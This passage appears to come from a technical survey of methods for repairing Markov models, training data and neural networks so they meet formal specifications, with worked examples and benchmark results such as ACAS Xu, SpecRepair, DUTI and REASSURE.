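minimise ‖Wδ‖₁
subject to A(u₀ + δ) ≤ b − m

Here W sets the cost of adjusting each device, A and b describe the physical limits, and m contains safety margins. The method then multiplies each limit's price by how far u₀ exceeded it, and divides the total cost among the limits in proportion to these products. If u₀ exceeded one limit by 10 units at a price of 3 and another by 5 units at a price of 2, the first would get 75% of the cost. A limit that u₀ already met gets no share, even if it restricts the repair.

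The calculation also depends on having the right limits. In tests on a 73-node power grid model, hot weather reduced the true capacity of some lines. Repairs based on the operator's assumed capacities were feasible on the true network in 89% of cases. Using measurements to find and correct the wrong capacities first raised this to 98%, while applying a 15% safety margin to every line instead lowered it to 77%. If a limit appears to make repair much harder, that is also a reason to check whether the limit is accurate.

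### Repairing the training data

If the training data contain errors, a model can violate its specification because it learned from wrong records. Data repair looks for the fewest records to drop so that the retrained model complies. Ghosh and colleagues give each record i a variable pᵢ, which is 1 if they keep the record and 0 if they drop it. Leaving out any additional domain constraints, the problem is:

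minimise |D| − ‖p‖²
over p and Θ*
subject to M(Θ*) ⊨ φ
and Θ* ∈ argmin over Θ of [R(D, p, Θ) + λΩ(Θ)]

|D| is the number of records and ‖p‖² is the number kept, so the first line counts the dropped records. The last line describes training, where R is the model's error on the kept records and λΩ is a term that discourages extreme parameters. The problem has two levels, because the outer one chooses the data and the inner one trains a model on them.

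For a Markov chain, maximum likelihood solves the inner problem directly. If record i moves from state s to state t nᵢ(s, t) times and leaves s nᵢ(s) times in total, the learned probability is:

P(s, t) = Σ pᵢ nᵢ(s, t) / Σ pᵢ nᵢ(s)

Each transition probability is now a ratio of polynomials in p. Parametric model checking can therefore turn the specification into an inequality in p, and the outer problem is to maximise ‖p‖² subject to that inequality. Solvers allow fractional values of pᵢ, which serve as the probability of keeping record i. Engineers can fix pᵢ = 1 for records they know to be reliable.

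In the patent application, Ghosh and colleagues apply this to the requirement that the car slow down with probability below 0.1. The solution keeps every drive in which the car changes lane. It also keeps 18% of the drives in which the car starts to move left and then slows down, but drops almost all other drives in which it slows down. They report that data repair becomes infeasible if it is allowed to drop less than 20% of the data. This result may depend on the apparent misprint in the weights. If the printed value of 98 is used, meeting the requirement means dropping about 36% of the data by weight, but if the value is 9.8, it means dropping only about 8%.

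### The sensor network: complying by forgetting failures

The wireless sensor network from the first section shows the main danger of data repair. Ghosh and colleagues tried repairing the data instead when their solver found no model repair that met the limit of 19 expected forwarding attempts per message.

In the records, 40% of forwarding attempts succeeded and 60% failed. Let p be the rate at which the repair keeps failures, divided by the rate at which it keeps successes. The retrained model then has a forwarding probability of:

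0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6p)

For two nodes, the records show messages being ignored half the time. The retrained probabilities of ignoring a message are 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5r), where q and r are the corresponding ratios. The solver returned p = 0.00001, q = 18.8129 and r = 18.813, with these effects:

| Probability | Original data | Repaired data |
|---|---|---|
| A forwarding attempt succeeds | 0.4 | 0.99998 |
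| Either of the two nodes ignores a message | 0.5 | 0.05 |

If the repair keeps every successful attempt, it keeps only one failure in 100,000. It also drops about 95% of the records in which the two nodes ignore a message. The retrained model satisfies the specification because almost no failures remain in its training data.

If the original records were accurate, the network has not improved, and its nodes still fail in 60% of their forwarding attempts. The original model met a limit of 100 attempts but not a limit of 40, so it predicted between 40 and 100 attempts per message. The retrained model predicts at most 19, so an engineer who relied on it would expect messages to need less than half as many attempts as they do. The earlier objection to changing probabilities that describe the world therefore also applies when the change is made to the data instead of the model.

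Data repair also cannot produce a Markov chain that direct repair could not, because engineers could enter the same transition probabilities by hand if the permitted set were wide enough. In the sensor network, model repair could change only the probabilities of ignoring a message, while data repair also changed the forwarding probability. The case for data repair is therefore that the dropped records are wrong, but the optimisation does not test whether they are. It selects records by their effect on the requirement, so it drops records of failures first, even when they are accurate.

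### Using trusted items to find wrong labels

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, start from evidence about which answers are correct. Their method, DUTI, uses a few examples whose labels experts have verified. It looks for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that makes the retrained model classify the verified examples correctly. If X and Y are the training inputs and labels, Y′ the new labels, and X̃ and Ỹ the verified inputs and labels, the problem is:

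minimise Distance(Y′, Y)
subject to Predictor = Train(X, Y′)
and Predictor(X̃) = Ỹ
and Predictor(X) = Y′

The last condition requires the retrained model to agree with the corrected labels it was trained on. This problem also has two levels and is hard to solve exactly, so Zhang and colleagues replace the last two conditions with penalties. They also replace the training step with the equation that holds at its optimum, which lets them follow a gradient. The search starts with a large penalty on label changes and repeatedly halves it, so it flags the labels with the strongest evidence against them first. It stops once it has flagged more labels than the experts have agreed to check.

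In one test, 100 points followed a sine wave, but Zhang and colleagues turned one of its peaks upside down, which made 24 labels wrong. They supplied three verified points, all near one side of that peak. DUTI flagged wrong labels across the whole peak, while two simpler methods found only those near the verified points and missed about half. In another test, 133 of 400 images of handwritten digits had wrong labels. With 160 verified images, DUTI proposed the correct label for more than half of the 133 in fewer than 200 suggestions. Zhang and colleagues simulated the errors because they knew of no public dataset with documented mistakes.

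DUTI can still flag correct labels. Even if every training label is right, a linear model may misclassify a verified example because the true boundary is curved or the training set has few examples nearby. The method therefore passes its suggestions to experts instead of applying them automatically. A similar precaution in the sensor network would be to test a few links directly before dropping any records. If about 60% of these test attempts also failed, the records would be accurate and the nodes would need fixing.

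## Repairing neural networks by finding and removing counterexamples

For a network whose specification covers infinitely many inputs, Boetius and colleagues write the repair problem as:

minimise J(θ)
subject to f_sat(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

Here θ is the list of weights and biases, J is the repair cost and X is the set of inputs that the specification covers. The satisfaction function f_sat is the score from the first section. It is non-negative exactly when the network's output is allowed. Problems with a constraint for each member of an infinite set belong to robust optimisation, a field first developed to handle uncertain data.

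### The counterexample loop

A solver cannot work through infinitely many constraints, so most repair methods keep a finite list of counterexamples and extend it when necessary. The list starts empty, and each round has three steps:

1. Find the lowest-cost parameters that give an allowed output for every input on the list.
2. Ask a verifier for the input in X that violates the specification most.
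3. If no input violates it, stop. Otherwise, add the new counterexample to the list and return to step 1.

If the loop stops, its result is optimal. The list contains only some of the constraints, so no network that meets all of them can have a lower cost than the lowest-cost network that meets those on the list. Boetius and colleagues prove that if step 1 finds only a local minimum each time, the final network is still a local minimum of the full problem.

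The list can also prove infeasibility. If no permitted change corrects all the counterexamples on it, no permitted change can satisfy the whole specification.

### One neuron, worked by hand

Suppose a model computes f(x) = wx + b, with w = 1 and b = 0. The specification requires f(x) to be at most 1 for every x between 0 and 2, and the cost is (w − 1)² + b².

The worst input is x = 2, where f(2) = 2. Correcting it requires 2w + b ≤ 1. The output at x = 2 must fall by 1, and the cheapest way to achieve this is to change w and b in proportion to their effects on that output, which are 2 and 1. This gives:

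w = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6
b = 0 − 1/5 = −0.2

Now f(2) = 1. Since w is positive, f is highest at x = 2, so the requirement also holds for every other input. The loop ends after one repair, at a cost of 0.2.

If the verifier returns x = 1.5 first, the constraint is 1.5w + b ≤ 1. The smallest change to the original parameters that satisfies it gives w ≈ 0.769 and b ≈ −0.154, which lowers f(1.5) to 1 but leaves f(2) at about 1.38. The verifier then returns x = 2 in a second round. The smallest change to the original parameters that satisfies both constraints again gives w = 0.6 and b = −0.2, so the weaker counterexample adds a round but does not change the result.

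As with the lane-change controller, the repair also changes behaviour that the specification does not protect. The output falls from 0 to −0.2 at x = 0 and from 1 to 0.4 at x = 1, although both original outputs were already within the limit.

### When the loop must stop

Boetius and colleagues found that whether the loop is guaranteed to finish after a finite number of rounds depends on the model, the input set and the verifier.

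| Model | Input set | Counterexample returned | Must the loop stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression and other linear models | Bounded, with flat sides | The worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | The worst, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst | Open |
| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst | No |
| Any, even a linear model | Any, even a bounded one | Any | No |

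The two positive results assume a linear specification, such as an upper limit on one output. The worst input is then a corner of the input set, as x = 2 was in the example. Once a corner is on the list, later repairs cannot violate the specification there, so the loop needs at most one repair for each of the finitely many corners. A box with five inputs has 32 corners and therefore needs at most 32 repairs.

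With an unbounded input set, the list can grow forever. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a small network that has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and must satisfy this condition for every real number x:

max(0, θ₁x + θ₂) + max(0, θ₁θ₂) ≥ 1

The cost is the second term. The parameters θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1 satisfy the condition at zero cost. But the solver may choose θ₁ = −1 and a large θ₂, which satisfies the condition for every x up to θ₂ − 1, also at zero cost. The verifier then returns a larger x, the solver raises θ₂, and this repeats forever.

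A bounded input set does not guarantee that the repair loop ends if the verifier may return any counterexample. In another of their examples, θ − x must be non-negative for every x between 0 and 1, and the cost is the absolute value of θ. The correct repair is θ = 1. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the verifier returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair raises θ only to the latest counterexample, so θ also approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1. A verifier that returned the worst input, x = 1, would end the loop after one repair.

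The open case matters most in practice, because specifications for neural networks usually have bounded input sets. The argument about corners fails here because a network's worst input can lie anywhere inside the set and can move whenever the parameters change. The argument from the unbounded case also fails, because the counterexamples cannot diverge to infinity.

Later work has not settled whether the repair loop always terminates. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) extends the loop to learned policies and repeats that it may not terminate in general. Kresse and colleagues prove that their method of repairing controllers terminates, but they assume a finite time horizon and a finitely branching search.

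### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Many repair methods are tested on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers originally stored the correct advice in a table. Replacing the table with neural networks reduced the storage needed from about 2 gigabytes to 2 megabytes, but introduced errors.

The system has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude range determine which network to use. The network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

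Engineers check ten safety properties. One applies when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, because the option with the highest score is the least recommended. In the experiments below, 34 of the 45 networks violated at least one property.

ACAS Xu is still a benchmark for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues included 186 of its verification problems in the 2026 competition, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. When researchers first tried these problems, some took days and some never finished. A repair loop may have to solve such a problem in every round.

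### Minimal weight changes from a verifier

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early version of the loop. It uses a verifier to find counterexamples, as is usual, and also to find the smallest weight change that removes them.

They illustrate the second task with a network whose two hidden neurons receive the input (3, 4):

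first neuron: max(0, 1·3 − 2·4) = 0
second neuron: max(0, 2·3 − 1·4) = 2

The score for label 1 is the first value minus the second, and the score for label 2 is the reverse. The scores are therefore −2 and 2, and the network picks label 2. Suppose label 1 should score at least as high, and the repair may change only the four weights shown, by amounts w₁ to w₄. The neurons then compute:

first neuron: max(0, 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5)
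second neuron: max(0, 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

Because the input is fixed, these are ordinary ReLU neurons whose inputs are the weight changes. Goldberger and colleagues give this new network to a verifier and ask whether any changes between −δ and δ produce the required scores. They search for the smallest δ that works by repeatedly halving the range. In this example, a repair exists for δ = 0.3 but not for δ = 0.25, and the search converges on 2/7, or about 0.286.

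That repair is optimal but not very useful, because it switches off the second neuron while the first stays off, so both scores are zero and the labels tie. For label 1 to score higher than the other label, δ must exceed 5/7 (about 0.714). *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* avoids ties by requiring a small gap between the scores.

The method can change only one layer, because changes in two layers would multiply each other. Each additional counterexample adds another copy of the new network to the query, which quickly becomes harder to solve. Changing only the output layer is much easier, and minimising the largest change then requires only a linear program.

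Goldberger and colleagues applied the loop to an ACAS Xu network and stopped it after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair. The first two repairs each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by about 0.003 or less. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggests that the network's fault was not confined to one small region.

A second experiment measured how much such changes reduced a network's accuracy. The network recognised handwritten digits with 97% accuracy, and its makers had also trained it to give particular labels to 100 unusual images as a hidden mark of ownership. Goldberger and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the output layer that would alter the network's labels for some of these images.

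| Images relabelled | Average accuracy, minimising the largest change | Average accuracy, minimising the sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 25 | 9% | Not tested |
| 100 | 5% | Not tested |

For one image, minimising the largest change altered almost all of the layer's 1,500 weights, while minimising the sum of the changes altered only one. Minimising the sum kept more accuracy on average, but in the worst case relabelling a single image reduced accuracy to 56%. These tests removed behaviour that the network had been trained to produce, so correcting an ordinary fault may do less damage.

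*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* extends the method to several layers by cutting the network in two. A search tries different new values for the neurons at the cut. For each choice, it repairs the two halves separately, so that the first half produces those values and the second half turns them into the right answer. The search keeps the smallest repair found before time runs out, which may not be the smallest possible.

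On a digit-recognition network, changing two layers instead of one helped very little. In 2,000 tests with one misclassified image each, the largest weight change averaged 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one. Average accuracy after repair was 93.97% with two layers and 93.94% with one. The one-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer and had a limit of 1,000 seconds.

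Cohen and Strichman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, dropped the loop and used a logic solver to search directly for weights with which the network meets the requirement on every input. This avoids the question of whether the loop will terminate, but the solver could handle networks with at most a few hundred parameters, far fewer than an ACAS Xu network has.

### Penalised retraining

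Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, remove counterexamples by continuing the network's training. Their cost is the training loss, to which they add a penalty for each counterexample xᵢ:

minimise loss(θ) + Σ μᵢ max(0, −f_sat(net_θ(xᵢ)))

A penalty is zero once the network handles its counterexample correctly. Each weight μᵢ starts at 1. If the network still gets a counterexample wrong when training ends, SpecRepair doubles that counterexample's weight and trains again.

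The one-neuron example shows why doubling works. Suppose the penalty weight for x = 2 started at 0.1. Minimising the penalised objective would give w = 0.9 and b = −0.05, so f(2) would be 1.75. Doubling the weight to 0.2 lowers f(2) to 1.5, and doubling it again to 0.4 lowers f(2) to exactly 1. The weight has then reached the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the threshold for penalties from the previous section. A neural network's training loss has many local minima, so for a network the result may not be the minimum-cost repair.

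After SpecRepair retrains the network, an optimiser searches for new counterexamples. SpecRepair calls a verifier only when the optimiser finds none, and typically needs to do so just once. If the verifier proves that the network complies, the repair has the same guarantee as one that used a verifier from the start.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other methods on 36 ACAS Xu repair problems, with a limit of three hours each. The training data were not public, so the researchers measured how often the repaired network gave the same advice as the original on random inputs.

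| Method | Problems repaired | Median agreement with the original | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Goldberger and colleagues' method | 0 | None repaired | 10,832 s |

nRepair sends inputs that violate the specification to a modified copy of the network. It was much faster than SpecRepair and repaired one more network, but it changed about one piece of advice in eight. DL2 adds logical constraints to training but does not check whether the final network satisfies them, and in 33 cases it did not. Goldberger and colleagues' method ran out of time on every problem. SpecRepair's own failures were six timeouts and two cases in which the verifier could not decide.

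The random inputs cover all flight situations evenly, so agreement in the situations that aircraft meet most often could be higher or lower than 99.5%.

In tests on a digit-recognition network with 97.8% accuracy, each repair had to make the network give the same label to all inputs close to one image. SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 cases, with a median accuracy of 96.0% afterwards, and nRepair succeeded in 84, with a median of 97.3%. When each repair had to correct ten images at once, nRepair never succeeded, while SpecRepair still succeeded every time but with a lower median accuracy of 93.1%.

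For ACAS Xu, engineers can also avoid repair because they still have the original table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a system that divides the inputs into boxes and finds those where the network provably agrees with the table. It stores the table's entries for the remaining boxes and checks these entries before using the network, so the combined system always agrees with the table. This requires a complete and correct reference, which most trained networks lack.

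### Worst counterexamples or quick ones

In theory, the loop needs the worst counterexample in each round. Most verifiers do not provide it, because they stop at the first one they find. In 2023, Boetius and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They modified a verifier to find the worst counterexample and compared it with an early-exit version, using SpecRepair's retraining to remove the counterexamples. The tests covered 34 ACAS Xu repairs, 50 repairs of a digit-recognition network and 150 repairs of smaller networks.

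Repairing with the worst counterexamples usually took fewer rounds, as in the one-neuron example. But finding them took so long that the early-exit verifier was faster overall in most of the ACAS Xu and digit-recognition repairs. On the smaller networks, the two approaches rarely differed in running time by more than 30 seconds. The endless sequence in the termination proof did not appear to be a practical problem, although the experiments do not show why.

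Falsifiers saved more time. Boetius and colleagues began the digit-recognition repairs with a falsifier that follows the gradient towards worse violations, and called the verifier only when the falsifier found no more counterexamples. The falsifier was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and sometimes found worse violations.

They also repaired 100 linear regression models from a database index. Each model's predictions had to stay within an error limit. Each model has one input variable, so the worst error is always at one of the two ends of that variable's range. Writing constraints for both ends gives a small quadratic program and makes the counterexample loop unnecessary.

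| Method | Models that comply, limit of 100 | Models that comply, limit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 72% | 97% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |

These figures include models that needed no repair. The quadratic program finds a repair whenever one exists, so 28% of the models could not meet the stricter limit. SpecRepair failed to repair another 14% that could meet it, and Ouroboros, which adds counterexamples to the training data, failed to repair 42% that could.

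### Repair by search

Recent methods can repair much larger networks, but many are evaluated on test data, without a proof that the repair works. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) changes the values that neurons pass on and leaves the weights as they are. It records which neurons respond differently to ordinary inputs and to inputs that an attacker has altered, then adjusts or switches off the neurons responsible. Changing a single layer improved accuracy on altered inputs by about 55% on average.

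*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* presents SHARPEN, a tool that searches for new weights. It first estimates how much each layer and neuron contributes to the fault, which leaves far fewer weights to adjust. It then uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly samples a group of candidate changes, ranks them and moves the next group towards the best ones, while learning which weights should change together. CMA-ES needs no gradients, so it also works where they are unreliable.

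One test concerned backdoors, hidden patterns that make a network choose an attacker's label. On one image classifier, SHARPEN reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks by 98.7% on average, and accuracy fell by 0.95%. On another, the success rate fell by almost 100% and accuracy rose by 4.7%. In tests on fairness, SHARPEN reduced a measure of unequal treatment by 78%, and accuracy fell by 1.8%. SHARPEN took about 181 seconds to repair a backdoor in a network called VGG16, while CARE, an older search method, took more than 39,000 seconds.

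These results have two limitations. SHARPEN's problem statement limits the loss of accuracy, but its search minimises a weighted sum of the violation, the accuracy loss, the shift in neuron values and the size of the change. As with the slack variables in the previous section, a network that minimises this sum may still violate the requirement. The backdoor tests located the faulty neurons by comparing the attacked network with its version from before the attack, but an owner who still had that version could use it instead of repairing the attacked one.

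### How hard repair is, and what rounding changes

Wurm showed in September 2026 that the difficulty of repair depends on which values the new weights may take. If the weights must come from a finite grid, such as multiples of 1/16, the problem lies in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there a patch such that every input complies?", which a program could answer by guessing the patch and confirming it with one call to a perfect verifier. If the weights may be any real numbers, Wurm places the problem in ∃∀ℝ, one level above ETR, the class that describes the repair of Markov models.

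Both results are upper bounds on the difficulty of repair. Wurm conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is among the hardest problems in each class. Cohen and Stricman had stated in 2022 that repair is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the ordinary polynomial hierarchy, even though their solver searches over real-valued weights.

A related theorem by Wurm traces the difficulty to the products of unknowns mentioned in the first section. The problem is to decide whether some weights within given intervals, together with some permitted input, can produce a particular output. It is complete for ETR even if the network has no ReLU functions and the intervals are so narrow that the weights can change only slightly. The same networks are easy to analyse when their weights are fixed. The proof uses only one input, so the theorem also applies to removing a single counterexample by changing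 several layers, at least in networks that use the same weight in more than one place.

Many tools search over real numbers and round the result afterwards, which can undo the repair, as it did for the lane-change controller. In the one-neuron example, the optimal repair is w = 0.6 and b = −0.2. Rounding to the nearest multiples of 1/16 gives 0.625 and −0.1875, which raises f(2) to 1.0625, above the limit of 1. The lowest-cost repair on this grid is w = 0.625 and b = −0.25, at a cost of about 0.203 instead of 0.2. Finding it requires searching the grid directly. A coarser grid can contain no valid repair, even when one exists over the real numbers.

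Restricting step 1 to a finite grid of permitted weights also guarantees that the loop eventually stops, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns, because each new counterexample rules out the current network. But the number of rounds could be enormous, since even ten weights with 256 possible values each allow about 10²⁴ networks.

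## Repairing neural networks with linear programs and proofs

A counterexample loop alternates between changing a network and verifying it, possibly many times. Writing the repair as a linear program whose constraints guarantee the requirement avoids this loop, because any solution is a correct repair. The difficulty is keeping the constraints linear, which restricts what the repair can change.

### One layer as a linear program

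Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, use a small example network that also helps to explain the other methods in this section. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, and its output is the sum of their values:

first neuron: max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)
second neuron: max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

The output must lie between 0 and 2. At the input (0.9, 0.9), the neurons have the values 1.7 and 0.9, so the output is 2.6, which violates the requirement.

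Suppose the repair changes the second neuron's weight on x₁ from 2 to 2 + v. At this input, the output becomes:

1.7 + (2 + v) · 0.9 − 0.9 = 2.6 + 0.9v

This is linear in v, and a limit of 2 requires v to be at most about −0.67. The hidden layer's other weights and biases also affect the output linearly, so the requirement at this input is one linear inequality in six unknown changes. Each further input adds another inequality. If the cost is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest of them, the repair problem is a linear program.

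The formula holds only while both neurons stay on, meaning that their weighted sums are positive. If the limit were 1.5 instead, the formula would give v ≈ −1.22. But the second neuron switches off at v = −1, so lowering v further has no effect. The network's output stays at 1.7, which still violates the limit.

In a deeper network, changing one layer can switch neurons on or off in every later layer. Each pattern of on and off neurons has its own linear formula, and each additional neuron doubles the number of possible patterns. Repairing a single layer is therefore NP-hard in general. A linear output layer is an exception because no neurons follow it.

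### Separating the pattern from the values

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) remove the switching problem with a decoupled network, which contains two copies of the original. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The other, the value channel, uses that on/off pattern to compute the output. The repair changes only the value channel, so the pattern for any input stays the same.

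In the example with a limit of 1.5, the activation channel keeps the second neuron on at (0.9, 0.9). With v ≈ −1.22, the neuron's weighted sum in the value channel is −0.2. An ordinary ReLU neuron would replace this with zero, but the value channel passes on −0.2. The output is therefore 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5, which matches the formula.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the output of a decoupled network is exactly linear in the weights of any single layer of the value channel. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change to that layer that corrects the network's outputs for a given list of inputs. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer can correct them all. The method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, which the value channel replaces with their tangent at the point the activation channel computes.

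The repair is guaranteed to be the smallest only among changes to the chosen layer. Another layer may allow a smaller repair, so engineers may have to solve a separate linear program for each layer.

The repaired network can also be discontinuous, as Fu and Li point out. In the example, the second neuron switches on at the line x₂ = 2x₁. Near the point (0.4, 0.8) on this line, the output is about 1 on the side where the neuron is off and contributes nothing. On the other side, the value channel contributes about −0.49, so the output drops to about 0.51, a jump that the original network does not have.

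### From points to whole regions

A requirement that covers a finite list of inputs is much weaker than one that covers infinitely many. For ReLU networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur reduce the infinite case to a finite one using the regions where the network is linear.

In the example, both neurons are on in a four-sided region with corners at (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), where the outputs are 0, 1.5, 3 and 2. As with the linear models in the previous section, the worst point is always a corner, so it is enough to keep the outputs at the four corners within the limits. Changing the value channel does not move the regions, so the corners to check stay the same. A linear program for the whole input square needs the corners of every region in it. It includes corners on a shared border once for each region, because the repaired network may give different outputs on the two sides.

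The number of regions limits this method. For a network with m neurons and an input set with n dimensions, Sotoudeh and Thakur expect the number of regions to grow roughly as mⁿ. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives about 90,000 regions in two dimensions but 2.4 trillion in five. They could compute the regions only for one- and two-dimensional sets, such as lines and flat slices.

### Drawdown and generalisation

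Sotoudeh and Thakur measure two effects of repair on inputs outside the specification, both in percentage points. Drawdown is the loss of accuracy on inputs unlike the repaired ones, and generalisation is the gain in accuracy on similar inputs that the repair did not use. They compare their method with fine-tuning, which continues training on the faulty inputs.

Their largest network was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. It was 93.6% accurate on ordinary images from nine classes, but only 18.6% accurate on a collection of unusually difficult photographs. The table shows the results of correcting up to 752 of these photographs, with a range where two fine-tuning settings had different results.

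| Images in the repair set | Drawdown, linear program | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Time, linear program | Time, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 8.2–10.2 | 1 min 39 s | 5–9 min |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 2 min 51 s | 12–27 min |
| 400 | 5.1 | 11.1–13.8 | 4 min 45 s | 34–69 min |
| 752 | 5.3 | 13.4–15.4 | 8 min 28 s | 82–153 min |

The linear-program figures are for whichever of ten layers had the lowest drawdown. Repairing an early layer sometimes reduced accuracy much more, so a minimal change to the weights does not guarantee low drawdown. With all 752 images, the method repaired seven of the layers, timed out on one, and proved that no repair existed for the other two.

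A second experiment covered infinitely many inputs. A digit-recognition network had 96.5% accuracy on clean images and 19.5% on foggy ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a line from each of 100 clean images to its foggy version and required the correct label at every point on the line, and so for every intermediate amount of fog. This produced 16,024 corner constraints.

| Method | Drawdown | Generalisation to other foggy images | Time |
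|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program, second layer | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s |
| Linear program, third layer | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, first setting | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, second setting | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 s |

With a good setting, fine-tuning generalised better than the linear program and had similar drawdown. But it used only points sampled from each line and gave no guarantee about the rest of the line. It was also sensitive to its settings, and with 50 lines the first setting left the network barely better than guessing.

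The third experiment used an ACAS Xu network that violated a safety property over a five-dimensional set. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten two-dimensional slices of that set in 21 seconds. The property allowed either of two pieces of advice, but a linear program cannot express "or". They therefore required, at each corner, whichever of the two had the better score in the original network. The repair introduced no errors at 5,466 test points where the network had been correct, while fine-tuning introduced 650. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known counterexamples outside the slices. The other 290 remained, since the proof covered only the ten slices and not the whole property.

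### Adding a patch for each faulty region

Changing a weight can affect outputs far from the faulty input. REASSURE, Fu and Li's method, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network for each faulty linear region. A linear program finds a patch p(x), a linear function plus a constant, that minimises the largest change to the output while ensuring that the corrected output meets the requirement throughout the region.

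In the example, one such patch is p(x) = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂:

| Corner | Original output | Patch | Repaired output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Any patch must change the output by at least 1 somewhere, because the output at (1, 1) must fall from 3 to 2. The patch that Fu and Li print for this example, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, does not work because it lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) to −0.3, which is below the lower limit.

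A second small network, g(x), confines the patch to its region. It equals 1 inside the region and falls steeply to 0 outside. The repaired network adds this term to the original output:

max(0, p(x) + K(g(x) − 1)) − max(0, −p(x) + K(g(x) − 1))

K is at least as large as the largest absolute value of p. Where g = 1, the term equals p(x), and where g = 0, both of its parts are zero. The result is an ordinary ReLU network without jumps, and its outputs can change only within the region and a narrow border around it.

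In one test, Fu and Li corrected 100 misclassified digits, and accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. Those digits were among the 10,000 test images, so they account for the whole gain, and the repair did not noticeably generalise to other images. On the same task, accuracy fell to 96.1% with the decoupled network and to 81.9% with fine-tuning. REASSURE also changed the labels of all 100 ownership images from Goldberger and colleagues' experiment without reducing accuracy, whereas their method did reduce it.

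Another test used a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs and 87 faulty regions. REASSURE repaired all of them in about 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. The decoupled method took 26 seconds, and accuracy fell to 85.6%. But each REASSURE patch added 66 parameters on average, so the 87 patches added about 5,700 to a network that had about 3,000.

For an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, Fu and Li attached the patches to a late hidden layer instead of the input. This makes the linear programs smaller, but each patch then covers a region of that layer's values rather than a region of the input. Two images that look different to a person can produce similar values there, so a patch for one can also affect the other. After they corrected 50 images, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

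Fu and Li state that REASSURE always finds a patch and that the patched network always meets its specification. Tao and Thakur reported in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024) that later work had disproved both claims. Engineers should therefore check a patched network with an independent verifier.

### Keeping the original architecture

Tao (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repaired networks without adding channels or patches. As Tao and Thakur explain in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, the method adds constraints that keep the on/off pattern fixed, instead of separating the pattern from the values. At every listed input, each neuron that should be on must have a positive weighted sum, and each neuron that should be off must have a sum of zero or less. The program may change the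 weights of one layer, plus the biases of that layer and all later ones. This avoids products of unknowns, so the constraints are linear.

In the example with a limit of 1.5, the pattern constraints require both neurons to stay on at (0.9, 0.9). This means v must stay above −1, so changing v alone cannot meet the limit. But lowering the first neuron's bias by 1.1 reduces that neuron's value from 1.7 to 0.6 and the output to 1.5, with both neurons still on.

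Engineers keep the original network's pattern by default, but a different pattern might allow a smaller change to the model. The linear program therefore finds the smallest change only among repairs with the chosen pattern. If the program is infeasible, no repair with that pattern exists, but one with a different pattern might.

The method can also repair a network across a whole region whose corners are known. If all the corners satisfy the same pattern constraints, the network is linear throughout the region, so output constraints that hold at the corners also hold at every point inside. In tests on digit-recognition, ImageNet and ACAS Xu networks, Tao found that the method was more efficient, scaled better and generalised better than the decoupled network and REASSURE.

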